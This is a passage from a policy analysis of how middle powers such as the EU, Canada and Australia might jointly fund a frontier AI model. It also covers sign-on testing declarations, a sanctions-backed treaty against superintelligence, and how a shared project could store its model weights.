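In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June cut-off, Leicht (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment sets out what a serious attempt by middle powers at a joint frontier project would take. The founding members would be the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on Washington for security, but would leave the invitation open to them.

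The project would cost about $500 billion over four years, mostly from public funds. Chips and data centres would take $275 billion to $300 billion of this, and staff about $65 billion. Another $80 billion, which Leicht calls "effectively a package of bribes", would fund cheaper electricity, payments to the regions that host data centres, and other measures to keep voters' support.

The company would have about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other staff. Many would come from American laboratories and bring knowledge of unpublished methods. Each government would appoint a "czar", a senior politician who would deal with the company and keep officials out of its technical work. Leicht thinks the company might release a frontier model within two years of its launch.

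The plan calls for about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. At the conversion used earlier for South Korea's order, that is 7.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing capacity as existed outside the United States and China in mid-2026. Even this might not keep the project at the frontier. It would spend an average of $125 billion a year, a rate Anthropic alone would pass before the end of 2027 if its spending on compute kept growing fourfold annually.

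Leicht expects Washington to try to block the chip sales. The members would respond by threatening to withhold Dutch lithography machines and other supplies that American chip companies need. Leicht hopes Nvidia would then lobby for the project to protect its business. The project would also need American AI agents to write code until it had its own, and American companies could refuse to sell them.

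Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a "fast-follower", a company that stays a few months behind the leaders. If Washington restricts access to the best models, a follower cannot study them, and if it does not, importing them is cheaper. This argument overlooks the situation middle powers faced in 2026, when access was usually available but failed for 18 days. A somewhat worse model would have been a useful backup then, at a small fraction of $500 billion.

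Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) offer a more optimistic plan in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They would combine Europe's public supercomputers with five planned "gigafactories" of at least 100,000 chips each, and rely on better algorithms instead of matching American spending. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and receive rights to the models in return. Governments would supervise the managers but leave daily decisions to them.

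The five gigafactories would have about a sixth as many chips as Leicht thinks necessary, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that construction had not begun. Abecassis and colleagues also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The count includes researchers who emigrated long ago, so it is weak evidence of how many would leave a job in California.

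Both plans depend on new money and talent producing a frontier model, which they might not. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj proposes that middle powers first use their combined hold over the supply chain to demand access to American models, and build their own only if that fails. Washington could defeat a coalition formed for either purpose by making separate offers to its members, but the failure would cost much less if nobody had spent $500 billion. But the first attempt would warn American companies to look for other suppliers, so a threat to withhold supplies might be weaker when the coalition later needed it to protect its chip deliveries.

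### What governments have agreed so far

AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (2026) describes large deals that Gulf and European investors have already made. In June the Emirati fund MGX, the French state bank Bpifrance and Mistral announced plans to expand their French data centre project to as much as three gigawatts. In September the Emirates promised to invest €40 billion in Germany, and in October Oman and Britain agreed that a British-founded company would develop a data centre in Oman.

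These deals make commercial sense for both sides. The war with Iran has made Gulf investors keener to put data centres abroad, while American conditions on chips limit which customers they can serve at home. European companies are acceptable customers under those conditions and need the capacity. But Mistral gets priority use of the French sites, so Emirati money may help France build a national model instead of giving it a reason to share one.

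Canada has sought partners more actively than any other government. Hogg (2026) reports in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented an alliance with Germany at a conference in September. The following month, a group of Canadian foreign policy experts called for a "Middle Power Charter" with the European Union. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, wants such a charter to cover control over technology and the governance of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) describes Canada's approach as a mix of domestic capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues, which falls short of a single joint laboratory.

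On 9 November Canada, France, the Netherlands, Finland, Norway and Bahrain signed a declaration supporting common methods for testing frontier models. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they will publish non-sensitive findings and create a shared collection of tests and results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed. Britain, the United States and China were not among the original signatories, though others can still join.

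Shared testing would help a government worried about accidents, but the most dangerous models may be ones that companies have not released. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, Bello (2026) urges Canada and the European Union to jointly demand information about these models. Middle powers would need this information before they could sensibly threaten an American or Chinese project.

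Britain has mostly received advice. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged it to help middle powers cooperate. In December, Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommended that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, which would require American and Chinese support.

| Initiative | Members | Money | Compute | Who decides | Status in December 2026 |
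|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht's project | EU, Canada and Australia at first | About $500 billion over four years | About 3 million chips | Company leaders, with a czar for each government | Proposal |
| Multinational blueprint | Left to the founding states | At least €20 billion in existing EU commitments, plus new funds | Public supercomputers and planned gigafactories | Managers under government supervision | Proposal |
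| Compute coalition | Democracies, including the United States | Mostly private | Data centres in each country | National governments and companies | Proposal |
| Gulf-European deals | UAE and Oman with France, Germany and Britain | €40 billion for Germany and over $1.3 billion for the first phase in Oman | Up to 3 gigawatts in France and about 1 in Germany | Investors and companies | Announced |
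| Paris declaration | Canada and five other states | No fund for a joint model | Shared tests, not chips | Each government | Signed |
| British coordination | Britain and possible partners | No fund for a joint model | No shared cluster | Each government | Under discussion |

Nobody is building a joint frontier model yet. Governments have found it much easier to agree on data centres and tests, which do not require them to decide who controls a model.

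### An agreement not to build

"How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence", the 2025 proposal mentioned earlier as an alternative to the Vassal's Wager, would use the same supply chain power for a different purpose. Middle powers would agree on red lines for dangerous AI research, accept a system for checking compliance, and restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries that stayed out. If an outsider crossed a red line, all the members would respond together with increasingly severe measures:

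1. Tighter export controls.
2. Sanctions on particular targets.
3. A broad trade embargo.
4. Complete economic isolation.

In the most extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defense. Acting together is meant to make the penalties predictable and to spread any retaliation across the coalition.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of the world's population. The European Union and Britain could roughly meet the GDP condition by themselves. But even with Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, they have less than 10 per cent of the world's people. The coalition would therefore need India or several other very populous countries, which might care more about getting AI than about stopping it.

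The system for checking compliance could come from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence. MIRI argues that such a treaty can work without every country joining, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services can detect and deter outsiders. This argument would be much stronger if the United States were a member, since middle powers control only part of that supply chain.

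MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty also recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. Threats by middle powers to attack American or Chinese data centres in this way would be about as hard to believe as a French nuclear threat over a training run.

Timing is a serious difficulty because sanctions work best while a superpower still thinks superintelligence is distant. Once it believes that a few more months will bring total victory, it may accept almost any temporary loss, as the 2025 proposal acknowledges. Middle powers would therefore have to act before the danger was obvious, when their voters would be least willing to pay for an embargo.

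The United States could also offer one member, such as South Korea, a better trade deal for leaving. Each departure would weaken the sanctions and make them more expensive for the remaining members. Members could agree on heavy penalties for leaving, but the governments most likely to leave would probably refuse to sign. The agreement depends on governments believing that superintelligence threatens their survival, and few have acted as if they believe this.

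If the agreement held, it would do more than a joint project to keep its members from becoming dangerous entrants, because they would have promised not to cross the red lines. But it could not run alongside Leicht's project for long, because Leicht's coalition would threaten to withhold Dutch machines unless Washington sold it chips, while the agreement's members would withhold the same machines until Washington stopped building.

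### Whether sharing replaces national projects

Sharing costs should persuade a government to give up its own project if its main worry is money. It is less likely to persuade a government that wants a model for prestige or to support domestic companies. In the 1980s, for example, France discussed a joint fighter aircraft with Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain. It wanted the leading role for its manufacturer, Dassault, and an aircraft that could fly from its carriers. France left in 1985 and built the Rafale, while the other four went on to build the Eurofighter.

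Leicht would deal with domestic interests by buying roughly half of the coalition's existing AI industry for about $25 billion and merging its teams into the new company. That would remove some rival laboratories but also give their founders and political allies a reason to oppose the project. French ministers who have spent years promoting Mistral might prefer to join the joint project and keep Mistral as well.

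A joint project also trains people who could later work on a national one, as Los Alamos did for Britain. Knowledge can reach countries outside the project too. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through a company, Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan was working for one of its Dutch subcontractors when he took the centrifuge designs that Pakistan used.

Pooling could still reduce the risk of a false alarm. If the five entrants in the earlier false-alarm example merged into one project, the two great powers would make four judgements a year instead of 12, and the yearly chance of a false alarm would fall from about 11 per cent to about 4 per cent.

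But the merged project would probably be closer to the frontier, since getting closer is the reason to merge. A project's distance from the frontier can matter more than the number of projects, so one successful joint project could alarm the great powers more than five weak national ones would.

The United States would be no more likely to bomb a joint project than a French one, but it could pressure the member most dependent on it or refuse to sell chips. China has fewer ways to apply pressure, but it might see the project as adding to Western power and try to steal the weights. A joint project might deter sabotage better than a single state could, because an attacker would offend every member at once. But it would be only as secure as its most careless member.

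### A member that wants to leave

Suppose France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway share one cluster in Norway and have trained a model close to the frontier. France wants to use the model for military planning, and the other four refuse. France decides to leave the project and asks for a copy of the weights, which it helped pay for.

Staying is worth 20 units to France, mostly because of the better models still to come. If France left with a copy of the current weights, it would keep only 12 of those units, since the model would soon be out of date. It would also forfeit a deposit worth 8 units. France would lose 20 − 12 + 8 = 16 units by leaving with the weights and 28 by leaving without them. If it values its military independence at 20 units, it would leave only with the weights. Washington could also persuade France to leave by offering it chips or access to American models.

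Leicht's plan includes such a deposit, because members would commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance and lose their share of the company if they left early. They would also have to decide where to keep the weights. They could encrypt the weights and split the key into five parts, with a set number of parts needed to load the model.

| Where the weights are | Can France leave with them? | Who can stop everyone using the model? |
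|---|---|---|
| A full copy in each country | Yes | Nobody |
| One unencrypted copy in Norway | Only with Norway's help, or by theft | Norway |
| Encrypted, with all five parts of the key required | Only if everyone agrees | Any member |
| Encrypted, with any three parts required | Only with two other members | Any three members |

Requiring all five parts gives every member a veto, as some versions of the Multilateral Force would have done. If each member has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing in a crisis, all five will agree only 59 per cent of the time. At least three will agree 99 per cent of the time, so requiring only three parts makes the model far more reliable. But France would have no veto, and the other four could shut it out as Washington shut out foreign users in June 2026.

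Encryption protects a stored copy better than a model in use. The chips in Norway have to compute with the weights, so Norwegian officials or a French engineer with enough access might be able to copy them from the running machines. The other members also couldn't make the French engineers forget what they had learned.

The members could agree in advance that a departing state may keep using the model over the internet for two years but may not take a copy of the weights. If France left, it would have to trust four governments it had just quarrelled with to keep the service running, so it would probably prefer to take the weights if it could.

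If France left with the weights, it would still have to show that it could train the next model itself before it counted as an entrant. With its returning engineers and Mistral's data centres, it might do so within a year or two. The other four would still have the cluster in Norway, so Washington and Beijing would then have two projects to watch.
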